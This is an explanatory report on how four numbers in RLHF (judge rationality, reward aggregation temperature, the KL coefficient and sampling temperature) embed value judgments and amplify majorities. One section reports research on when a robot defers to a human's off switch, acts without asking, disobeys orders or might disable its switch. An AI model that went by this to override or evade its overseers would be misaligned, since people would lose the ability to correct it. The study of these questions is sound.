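# Temperature and Regularization Coefficients as Value Judgments in AI Alignment

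## Four numbers set during training and use

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. After its initial training on a huge body of text, it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the release of ChatGPT popularized.

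Anyone who trains a model this way and then uses it has to choose four numbers. The first represents how reliable the designer assumes the human judges are. The second determines how conflicting scores are combined, the third how far training may move the model from its starting point, and the fourth how random the finished model's word choices are. Developers usually report these numbers among the tuning details, if at all. The easiest way to see what each number does is to follow one prompt from start to finish.

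### One prompt and two answers

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A warmly acknowledges the stress and suggests one practice run, then rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Both give sensible advice and differ mainly in style, which is hard to write down as a rule but easy for a person to judge.

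A language model builds either answer out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the computation for non-specialists. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because only the gap between logits matters.

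The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Researchers call this distribution a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

Before collecting any comparisons, developers usually train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. They then keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference policy, and later training penalizes the model for departing from it. We assume here that the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and we ignore all other possible answers.

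### The judge and the reward model

A person now sees both answers and picks one, but not everyone picks the same one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time in the work on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the standard template for RLHF. These labelers had already passed a screening that selected partly for agreement with the researchers.

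To turn choices into scores, a designer needs some assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden value u to the judge, and the chance that the judge picks A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(b(u_A − u_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The multiplier b is the rationality coefficient, which measures how consistently the judge picks the answer they value more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this form of the model and gives each person their own values.

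Suppose a judge values the warm answer one point more than the blunt one. The judge picks the warm answer 50% of the time when b = 0, 73% when b = 1, and 95% when b = 3. As b grows without limit, the percentage approaches 100%.

The designer sets b̂, the assumed rationality coefficient in the formula for learning from the comparisons. The true b is a fact about people, which no developer can set. b̂ is usually 1, and usually nobody mentions it, because the standard formula leaves the coefficient out, which Kaufmann and colleagues explain has the same effect as fixing it at 1. There are other ways to allow for error. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 paper by Christiano and others that assumed judges follow the standard formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random.

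Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that makes it output one score r for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. For each comparison, training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts for this step.

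If 73 of 100 judges chose the warm answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about one point. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so the warm answer can score 1 and the blunt one 0. A designer who assumed b̂ = 2 would infer a gap of half a point from the same votes, because more reliable judges would need a smaller gap to split 73 to 27.

This calculation treats the 100 judges as if they were one person. Some of the 27 may have clicked carelessly, and others may dislike being comforted by a machine, but the fitted score doesn't reflect the difference. Gölz and colleagues say the score describes a "mythical user" whose values best explain the votes but who may not match anyone in the population.

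### Combining several scores

Many developers train more than one reward model. They may want separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a simple weighted average as the common way to merge these scores. Developers may also train several versions of the same reward model, because disagreement among the versions is a sign that the score is unreliable.

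An average lets a high score make up for a low one. A more cautious developer could count only the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are limits of a single formula:

combined score = −τ · log(average of e^(−r/τ)).

Here τ is the aggregation temperature. If two reward models give the warm answer scores of 1 and 0, the plain average is 0.5 and the worst score is 0. The formula gives 0.49 at τ = 10, 0.38 at τ = 1, and 0.07 at τ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues derived the formula for uncertainty about one reward, but the arithmetic is the same when the scores measure different qualities. A developer who takes a plain average has in effect chosen an infinite τ without writing it down.

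### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can lead to reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and with enough training the model will learn answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

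Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They measure the movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and reference policy π_ref it is

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

summed over all answers y. It is zero when the two policies are identical. It becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Despite the common phrase "KL distance", it is not a true distance, since swapping the two policies generally changes the result. Training then aims to maximize

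E[r] − β · KL,

where E[r] is the average score of the policy's answers and β is the KL coefficient, the price of each unit of movement. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use a penalty of this type.

In the running example the reference policy splits its answers evenly. The table compares staying there with two alternatives, using natural logarithms.

| Share of warm answers | Average score | KL | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 5 |
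|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | **0.61** | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | **0.93** | 0.31 | −2.47 |

Of these three policies, the one that always gives the warm answer wins at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the 80% policy wins, and at β = 5 the model does best by not moving at all. The judges cast the same votes in every column. (The best policy overall has an exact formula, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, state as the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.)

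Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons. Calandriello and colleagues note that in theory DPO leads to the same best policy as training with a separate reward model. The KL coefficient, β, remains in DPO's formula, so developers still have to choose its value.

### Drawing an answer

The trained model produces only a probability for each possible next token, so a separate step has to select one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this step to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next, and the process repeats.

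The sampling temperature T changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before one is drawn. The software divides every logit by T and then applies softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Suppose the trained model gives probability 0.8 to the token that opens a warm answer and 0.2 to the one that opens a blunt answer. These probabilities stay the same at T = 1. The probability of the warm opening rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 1, because the warm opening is the more probable token.

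Both extremes of temperature work poorly for ordinary writing. Aboulalaâ explains that always taking the most probable token tends to produce flat text and repetitive loops. High temperatures make implausible tokens more likely to be chosen, so operators usually combine temperature with a cutoff that removes the least likely tokens. Temperature accounts for only some of the variation that users see. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the mix of requests a server is handling, or small numerical differences in its calculations, can shift the probabilities before sampling.

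An operator can change T between requests because doing so doesn't alter the model's parameters, but changing β requires training again.

### The four numbers side by side

| Number | Where it enters | Who sets it | Near zero | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality coefficient, b (assumed value b̂) | Learning scores from human comparisons | Nobody sets b; the designer of the reward model sets b̂, usually by leaving it at 1 | Choices are coin tosses and carry no information | Judges never pick the answer they value less |
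| Aggregation temperature, τ | Merging several scores into one | The team that designs the training score, often implicitly by averaging | Only the worst score counts | Scores are averaged |
| KL coefficient, β | Training the policy | The team that runs the training | The policy chases the highest score, however far that leads from the reference | The policy stays at the reference |
| Sampling temperature, T | Drawing each token of an answer | The provider or, where the provider allows it, the developer or user | The most probable token always wins | Every token is equally likely |

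Each of the four numbers rescales a set of scores inside an exponential, which controls how much a given difference in score matters. The rationality coefficient b multiplies the scores and the other three numbers divide them, so a high b sharpens a distribution as a low T does. Researchers have applied the word "temperature" to all four. It comes from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels.

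### A warning about symbols

The shared mathematics has led to confusing notation. Lambert uses β for the KL coefficient, Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the rationality of the judges, and Hahami and colleagues use it for both the KL coefficient and the aggregation temperature, though they add that the two "need not coincide". Gölz and colleagues also use β for the judges' rationality, which they call a temperature even though raising it makes choices less random. They use τ for an upper limit on the KL divergence, while Calandriello and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient.

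The notation is easiest to misread in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β. A large β in this survey lets the model drift further from its reference policy, the opposite of its effect in Lambert's textbook. Sampling temperature also has other symbols, including β in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) and τ in *BEAVER* (2025), a work on verifying model outputs.

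From here on, β means only the KL coefficient, and larger values keep the model closer to the reference policy. I use b for the judges' rationality, τ for the aggregation temperature and T for the sampling temperature, even where the original papers use different symbols.

### Value judgments

In this report, a value judgment is a choice that evidence alone cannot settle because it depends on which outcomes, errors or people should count for more. A survey can show that 27 of 100 judges preferred the blunt answer, but not how often a model serving all 100 should give it. Halpern and colleagues argue that standard reward learning settles such questions implicitly, by treating conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth. People disagree about whether choosing a coefficient is a value judgment, and the answer may differ among the four. It depends on what each number commits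 its user to and how the people who set it arrive at its value.

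## Formal results: what the rationality coefficient assumes about judges

The formula that turns people's choices into scores is almost a century old. Psychologists and statisticians developed it to describe tastes, sensations and chess results. Anyone who uses its rationality coefficient, b, to train a language model adopts those researchers' assumptions about people.

### From sensations to reward models

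The psychologist Louis Thurstone published an early version of the idea in 1927. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Thurstone supposed that every item has a true strength, which a person perceives with normally distributed random error. The person prefers whichever item seems stronger at that moment. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a different formula to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Their model also fits Thurstone's account if the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. The two models usually give very similar results. In both, b measures how narrow the errors are, so halving their spread doubles b.

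In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula in a different way, from a choice axiom. The axiom requires, in effect, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of what other options are available. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that Luce and other founders of the field were describing individuals. It also proves that if every person follows a Bradley-Terry model but people's values differ, no single Bradley-Terry model can in general reproduce their combined votes on three or more answers. The formula also can't represent circular preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no set of scores can rank each item above the one it beats.

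Computer scientists adopted the formula when they began to infer people's goals from their behaviour, a field known as inverse reinforcement learning. Some early methods looked for goals under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a 2008 method by Ziebart and others mostly replaced these. It assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) notes that the 2008 method amounts to setting b to 1. Christiano and others (2017) then used neural networks to learn the scores from comparisons, and language model developers later adopted this approach.

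### A judge who is good enough on average

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula from the limits of human ability. Herbert Simon had argued that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Jeon and colleagues express this idea mathematically by having a person's choices fall short of the best available value by some amount ε on average.

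That average doesn't determine how often the person picks each option. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to a judge whose choices average 1.575 points, so that ε is 0.425. The judge might pick the best answer 79% of the time, the worst 21% and the middle one never. Picking them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time gives the same average. Jeon and colleagues choose between such patterns by the principle of maximum entropy, which tells an analyst to take the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, so as to assume nothing else. If p(c) is the probability of choosing option c and u(c) is its value, the problem is to

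maximize −Σ p(c) · log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) · u(c) = u_max − ε and Σ p(c) = 1.

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint and sets the derivative with respect to every p(c) to zero. If b is the multiplier on the average value, the result is

log p(c) = b · u(c) + constant,

which means that p(c) is proportional to e^(b·u(c)). With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example with three answers, the solution is the 67%, 24% and 9% pattern, with b = 1.

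The coefficient b falls as the tolerated error ε rises. For two answers one point apart, an ε of 0.05 corresponds to b = 2.9 and an ε of 0.27 to b = 1. At an ε of 0.5, the judge chooses at random and b is zero. Above 0.5, b is negative because the judge picks the worse answer more often than the better one.

An analyst who knows only an average can use this derivation to decide what to assume, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy applies to choice, as Hamilton and colleagues mention. Maximizing entropy also adds nothing in an ordinary comparison of two answers, because the average shortfall alone fixes both probabilities. A designer who uses the same b for every prompt also assumes that the shortfall varies with the stakes in one particular way. At b = 1, the average shortfall is 0.27 when the answers are one point apart but 0.14 when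 they are three points apart.

A harder problem is that people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that when someone repeats the same error, any inference that treats errors as random will be distorted. Under the formula, a judge who always clicks on the longer answer without reading either one looks the same as a judge who strongly prefers longer answers.

### Choices reveal only a product

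The formula contains b and the values only as a product. A careful judge with b = 4, who values the warm answer half a point more than the blunt one, picks it 88% of the time. An erratic judge with b = 0.5, who values it four points more, also picks it 88% of the time. Collecting more votes of the same kind cannot distinguish the two judges, on this prompt or any other, because multiplying all of a judge's values by eight and dividing b by eight leaves every probability unchanged.

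Armstrong and Mindermann prove a broader result about people whose goals and decision-making are both unknown. Everything a person does is compatible with any goals if the analyst can assume anything about how the person turns goals into actions. Someone who always picks warm answers may want warmth and choose sensibly, want bluntness and always choose the opposite, or want nothing and act from habit.

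Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest and the backwards one is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is not a full proof, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply, and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

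Setting b̂ to a positive number is an assumption of this kind, since it rules out the backwards judge in advance, though few people would object to that. The exact size of the number also seems harmless with only one judge, because rescaling all of a person's values leaves their ranking of the answers unchanged. The size matters once a designer has to weigh one person's values against another's.

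### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben compare the same two answers. Ana gains one point if the model gives answer A instead of answer B, and Ben loses one point. Ana judges very consistently, with b = 4, and picks A 98.2% of the time. Ben is more erratic, with b = 1, and picks A 26.9% of the time. If each of them supplies half the votes, A wins 62.5% of the comparisons. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models the pooling of annotators' votes in the same way, as an average of their individual probabilities.)

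A designer who assumes b̂ = 1 and fits one score to the pooled votes will conclude that A is better by 0.51 points. In fact the two stakes are equal and opposite, so the average difference is zero. The designer cannot discover this from the votes, because other versions of Ana and Ben would have voted identically:

| Ana's b | Ana's gain from A | Ben's b | Ben's loss from A | Share of votes for A | True average gain from A |
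|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 62.5% | −0.75 |

The problem remains even if the designer keeps the two sets of votes separate. With b̂ = 1, the designer infers a gain of 4 for Ana and a loss of 1 for Ben. With b̂ = 2, the figures are 2 and 0.5. Any shared value makes Ana's inferred stake four times as large as Ben's. A shared b̂ therefore assumes that people who choose equally consistently care equally strongly. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and they have long disagreed about whether evidence can ever support one. If Ben chooses erratically only because he is reading in his second language, a shared coefficient still shrinks his inferred stake.

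Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn people's average reward from anonymous comparisons. In one of their examples, two equally large groups value three answers at 6, 1 and 4 points and at 3, 9 and 4 points. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best. DPO ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer wins. When b = 1, it favours the first answer over the second. When b = 0.5, the judges have the same values but choose more noisily, and DPO favours the second answer over the first.

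The noisier judges produce the better ranking here because near-certain votes barely vary with how much people care. The first group prefers the first answer to the middle one by five points, and the second group prefers the middle one by six. At b = 1, both groups vote for their preferred answer more than 99% of the time. At b = 0.5, they do so 92% and 95% of the time, a wider gap that reflects the second group's stronger preference.

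### Error or real difference

The 37.5% of votes against answer A, like the 27 judges' votes for the blunt answer, could reflect carelessness or a different taste. If the minority made no mistake, the designer has much weaker reasons to follow the majority.

Some technical work treats disagreement mainly as error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the coefficient to describe an annotator's ability, which helps determine how many comparisons the annotator labels correctly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports training ten reward models on a set of comparisons published by Anthropic. The researchers suspected that a label was incorrect if the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, and ambiguous if the gap was small. They then compared the human labels with GPT-4's and found that agreement rose with the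 strength of the preference. But GPT-4's labels are also opinions, so this check can't distinguish a wrong label from a minority taste that neither GPT-4 nor the ten models share.

This treatment is right for some questions. A vote for an answer with the wrong boiling point of water is a mistake, whoever casts it. It is harder to say what a mistake would be when someone prefers blunt advice before a presentation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models don't capture this distinction well, rewarding a decisive choice about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from stable preferences, others from weak ones that depend on context, and others from people who had no preference until someone asked.

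*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that we can't always tell from anonymous votes why judges disagree. When judges split evenly between A and B, every judge might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody might have a preference but the form might not allow a tie. All three populations produce the same votes, so no statistical test on those votes can reliably tell them apart, however many votes there are. A designer should average out random choices, but might give people with firm opposing preferences different answers, and should ask more questions of people with no preference. The proof doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so a better scoring formula wouldn't help.

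### Repeated labels and calibration questions

Asking the same judge twice can help separate noise from lasting disagreement. Suppose again that 73% of votes favour the warm answer. Two judges drawn at random will disagree 39% of the time. If all the judges share the same values and the split is pure noise, one judge who answers twice will also give conflicting answers 39% of the time. If 73% of judges always pick the warm answer and 27% always pick the blunt one, no judge will ever change their answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the rate at which two judges disagree and the rate at which one judge gives conflicting answers measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Allowing judges to abstain shows how many have no preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes work that calls for a third response option, because two-way labels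 can mix up the signals from different groups.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on simulated judges who behaved exactly as the theory assumes. With only anonymous votes, 512 per question, the method chose the right response little more often than chance. It became reliable only when they added both repeated labels and the option to abstain, with at most 64 of each per question. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data because it has to cover the worst case. For a single question that lies 0.1 from the cut-off between two responses, it requires about 15,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence.

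The theory also assumes that a judge's two answers are independent once the judge's views are fixed. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are. Lasting disagreement can also come from misread instructions rather than values. Someone who misreads the instructions will do so consistently, and Saravanan and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate this from a real difference in outlook. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to the comparisons but doesn't treat it as a measure of annotation noise, since disagreement can be legitimate.

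Repeating the question doesn't separate b from the values either. If Ana and Ben each answered a hundred times, Ana would pick A about 98 times and Ben about 27. All three rows of the table predict those numbers.

Calibration questions, whose answers the designer already knows, address this problem more directly. If Ana gets 98% of them right and Ben gets 73%, the designer can infer that b is 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, assuming a right answer is worth one point to each of them. But that assumption is itself an interpersonal comparison of utility. The designer must also assume that carefulness carries over from factual questions to matters of taste. Ben may be careless about arithmetic and still know exactly how he likes people to comfort him. These assumptions can be sensible, and experiments can test whether a fitted b̂ predicts choices better than the default of 1, but better predictions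 wouldn't show that a point is worth the same to Ana as to Ben.

### How far a machine should defer

The assumed coefficient also affects how much authority a person has over a robot. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice that reveals what a person values, like comparisons and demonstrations. Their formula for combining several kinds of feedback gives each kind its own coefficient, b, and the robot learns little from a kind with a low b.

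*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure of the value U that a particular action has for them. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A noisy person allows the action with probability σ(bU), so the robot has to weigh its own possible error against the person's.

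Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +1 and a 30% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth σ(b) − 0.3, which is 0.70 for a perfectly rational person, 0.43 at b = 1 and 0.32 at b = 0.5. So the robot waits for permission if its designer assumed b̂ = 1 and acts without asking if its designer assumed b̂ = 0.5. The two options are equally good at b = 0.85, where the person makes the right decision 70% of the time, as often as the robot would alone. A robot that is 90% sure the action is worth +1 will wait only if b̂ is above 2.2.

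Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

advantage of waiting = s² · (average slope of the person's response) − |m| · (chance that the person overrules the robot).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. A robot should defer when it is uncertain and the person is responsive, but not when it is confident and the person is erratic. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

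Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes robots less useful, especially when they have many actions to choose from. Their game is deliberately small, with one person, one decision and no other source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn might disable its switch, find out more and then decide. The robot's objective also matters. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where the robot aims to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals, allowing for human mistakes gives it a reason to ask for confirmation.

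Milli and colleagues extend the question to a person who gives a series of orders. They compare a robot that obeys every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that makes the best possible estimate outperforms the obedient one, which requires it to disobey sometimes. The more erratic the person, the larger the eventual advantage, though the robot takes longer to reach it because erratic orders carry less information.

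These results assume the robot has the right model of the person. If the model omits something the person cares about, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. Including irrelevant considerations makes the robot more obedient and does less harm. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of obedience, for example by having the robot follow the first ten orders while it checks whether its model can account for them.

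They also prove that a wrong b̂ doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means taking the estimate under which the orders are most probable. Changing b̂ multiplies all the robot's estimated values by the same factor, so the best action remains the best. But b̂ can change the actions of a robot that also starts with prior beliefs about the person's values, because b̂ determines how quickly the orders outweigh those beliefs.

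Language model training has elements of both. Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, so a wrong b̂ doesn't change which answer scores highest. The KL penalty then makes the scale of the scores matter again, and the reference policy acts as the prior. If 73% of votes favour the warm answer, the reference policy is evenly split and β = 1, the best policy gives the warm answer 73% of the time under b̂ = 1 and 62% of the time under b̂ = 2. Halving β would raise the 62% to 73%. For one pooled set of votes, b̂ and β affect the final policy only through their product, so when a developer leaves b̂ at 1, the choice of β alone sets that product.

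## Formal results: how the KL coefficient and sampling temperature magnify majorities

Suppose again that 73 of 100 judges prefer the warm answer and that the reference policy is evenly split. If b̂ and β are both 1, the best policy gives the warm answer 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1, a common choice, raises this to 99.995%.

### The policy that training aims at

Written out in full for one prompt, the training problem is to

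maximize Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), subject to Σ π(y) = 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with the technique that Jeon and colleagues applied to judges. Attaching a multiplier λ to the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

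It follows that log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, where the warm answer scores 1 and the blunt one 0, the best policy at β = 1 earns a total of 0.620, slightly more than the 0.607 that an 80% share would earn. At β = 5 the best share is 55%.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

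π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

The exponential factor approaches 1 as β grows, so the odds return to those of the reference policy. As β shrinks toward 0, the factor grows without limit, and the policy settles on the highest-scored answer that the reference policy could give. When two answers have the same score, the factor is exactly 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that no choice of β then changes their relative odds, so a good answer that the reference policy rarely gives stays rare compared with an equally good one that it gives often.

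Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that if all scores lie between −B and B, training to the optimum multiplies or divides an answer's probability by at most e^(2B/β). With B = 1, that limit is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers, because every answer the reference policy could give keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalized objective often causes collapse by design, and that a collapsed model may have been trained correctly. The mathematics is the same, but the two sides disagree about what counts as "collapse". An answer with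 a probability of one in a million is still possible, but hardly any user will see it.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. Here π_ref is the prior and e^(r/β) is the evidence. They show that maximizing E[r] − β · KL is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to π*, which they treat as the updated distribution.

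This gives the KL penalty a purpose beyond guarding against a faulty reward model. Without it, the best policy would always give the top-scored answer, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues think that would be bad for a language model, though they grant that in tasks such as translation people may want only the best output.

In this reading, β determines how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that with a very weak penalty the model treats the reward as absolute truth, and with a strong one it makes only a modest update. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning counts each piece of evidence once, which corresponds to β = 1 if e^r measures the evidence. A developer who picks β = 0.1 would then be counting the same evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they acknowledge that their view so far offers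 little guidance on choosing such settings.

The reference policy reflects how often a model would write each answer, whereas a prior usually expresses a belief about what is true. Most of the reference policy comes from the huge body of text used in initial training. Korbak and colleagues list offensive language, social bias and dishonesty among the features that models pick up there. The rest comes from example answers that developers wrote, commissioned or chose before freezing the policy. The writing habits of the people who produced the original text therefore count in the formula as votes on how an assistant should comfort a nervous speaker, even though those people weren't voting on that.

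The judges are a narrow group too. According to Korbak and colleagues, most RLHF studies up to 2022 had recruited crowdworkers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. So β partly determines how much the preferences of a few paid judges count relative to the habits of many unpaid writers. A larger β shifts weight from the judges to the writers, which doesn't make the result more neutral.

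### From votes to answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, connect the formula directly to votes. Suppose a share p of the judges prefers answer y and the rest prefer y′. They prove that the best policy satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and the corresponding expression for y′ has 1 − p in place of p.

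The proof takes two steps. Fitting a reward model with b̂ = 1 to a large number of votes makes the predicted share equal the actual one, so

p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))).

So e^(r(y)) is proportional to p, and e^(r(y′)) to 1 − p. The optimal policy contains the factor e^(r/β), which is e^r raised to the power 1/β. Substituting p and 1 − p for e^r gives the result. The result also holds for DPO, which has the same optimum.

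With an evenly split reference policy, the majority's answer appears this often:

| Share of votes | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.2% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 62.5% | 53% | 62.5% | 74% | 99.4% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 57% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the exponent is 1, and the policy gives each answer as often as the judges chose it. Any smaller β produces majority amplification, in which the policy gives the majority's answer more often than the majority's share of the votes. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100.

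We can also picture the column for β = 0.1 as the verdicts of a jury. Suppose we draw ten judges at random, and keep drawing a new ten until all of them agree on an answer. The chance that ten judges all favour y is p^10, so this procedure produces exactly the percentages in the table. At β = 0.01 the jury has a hundred members. A minority of 20% can almost never fill a jury of ten, nor can a minority of 45% fill one of a hundred.

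The 62.5% row matches the pooled votes of Ana and Ben. At β = 0.1 the model gives Ana's answer 99.4% of the time, although neither answer is better for the two of them on average.

An answer can benefit without majority support. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many answers by replacing p with the share of people who like an answer best, assuming that one set of scores can describe everyone's choices. If four answers are the favourites of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of people, the first appears 75% of the time at β = 0.1.

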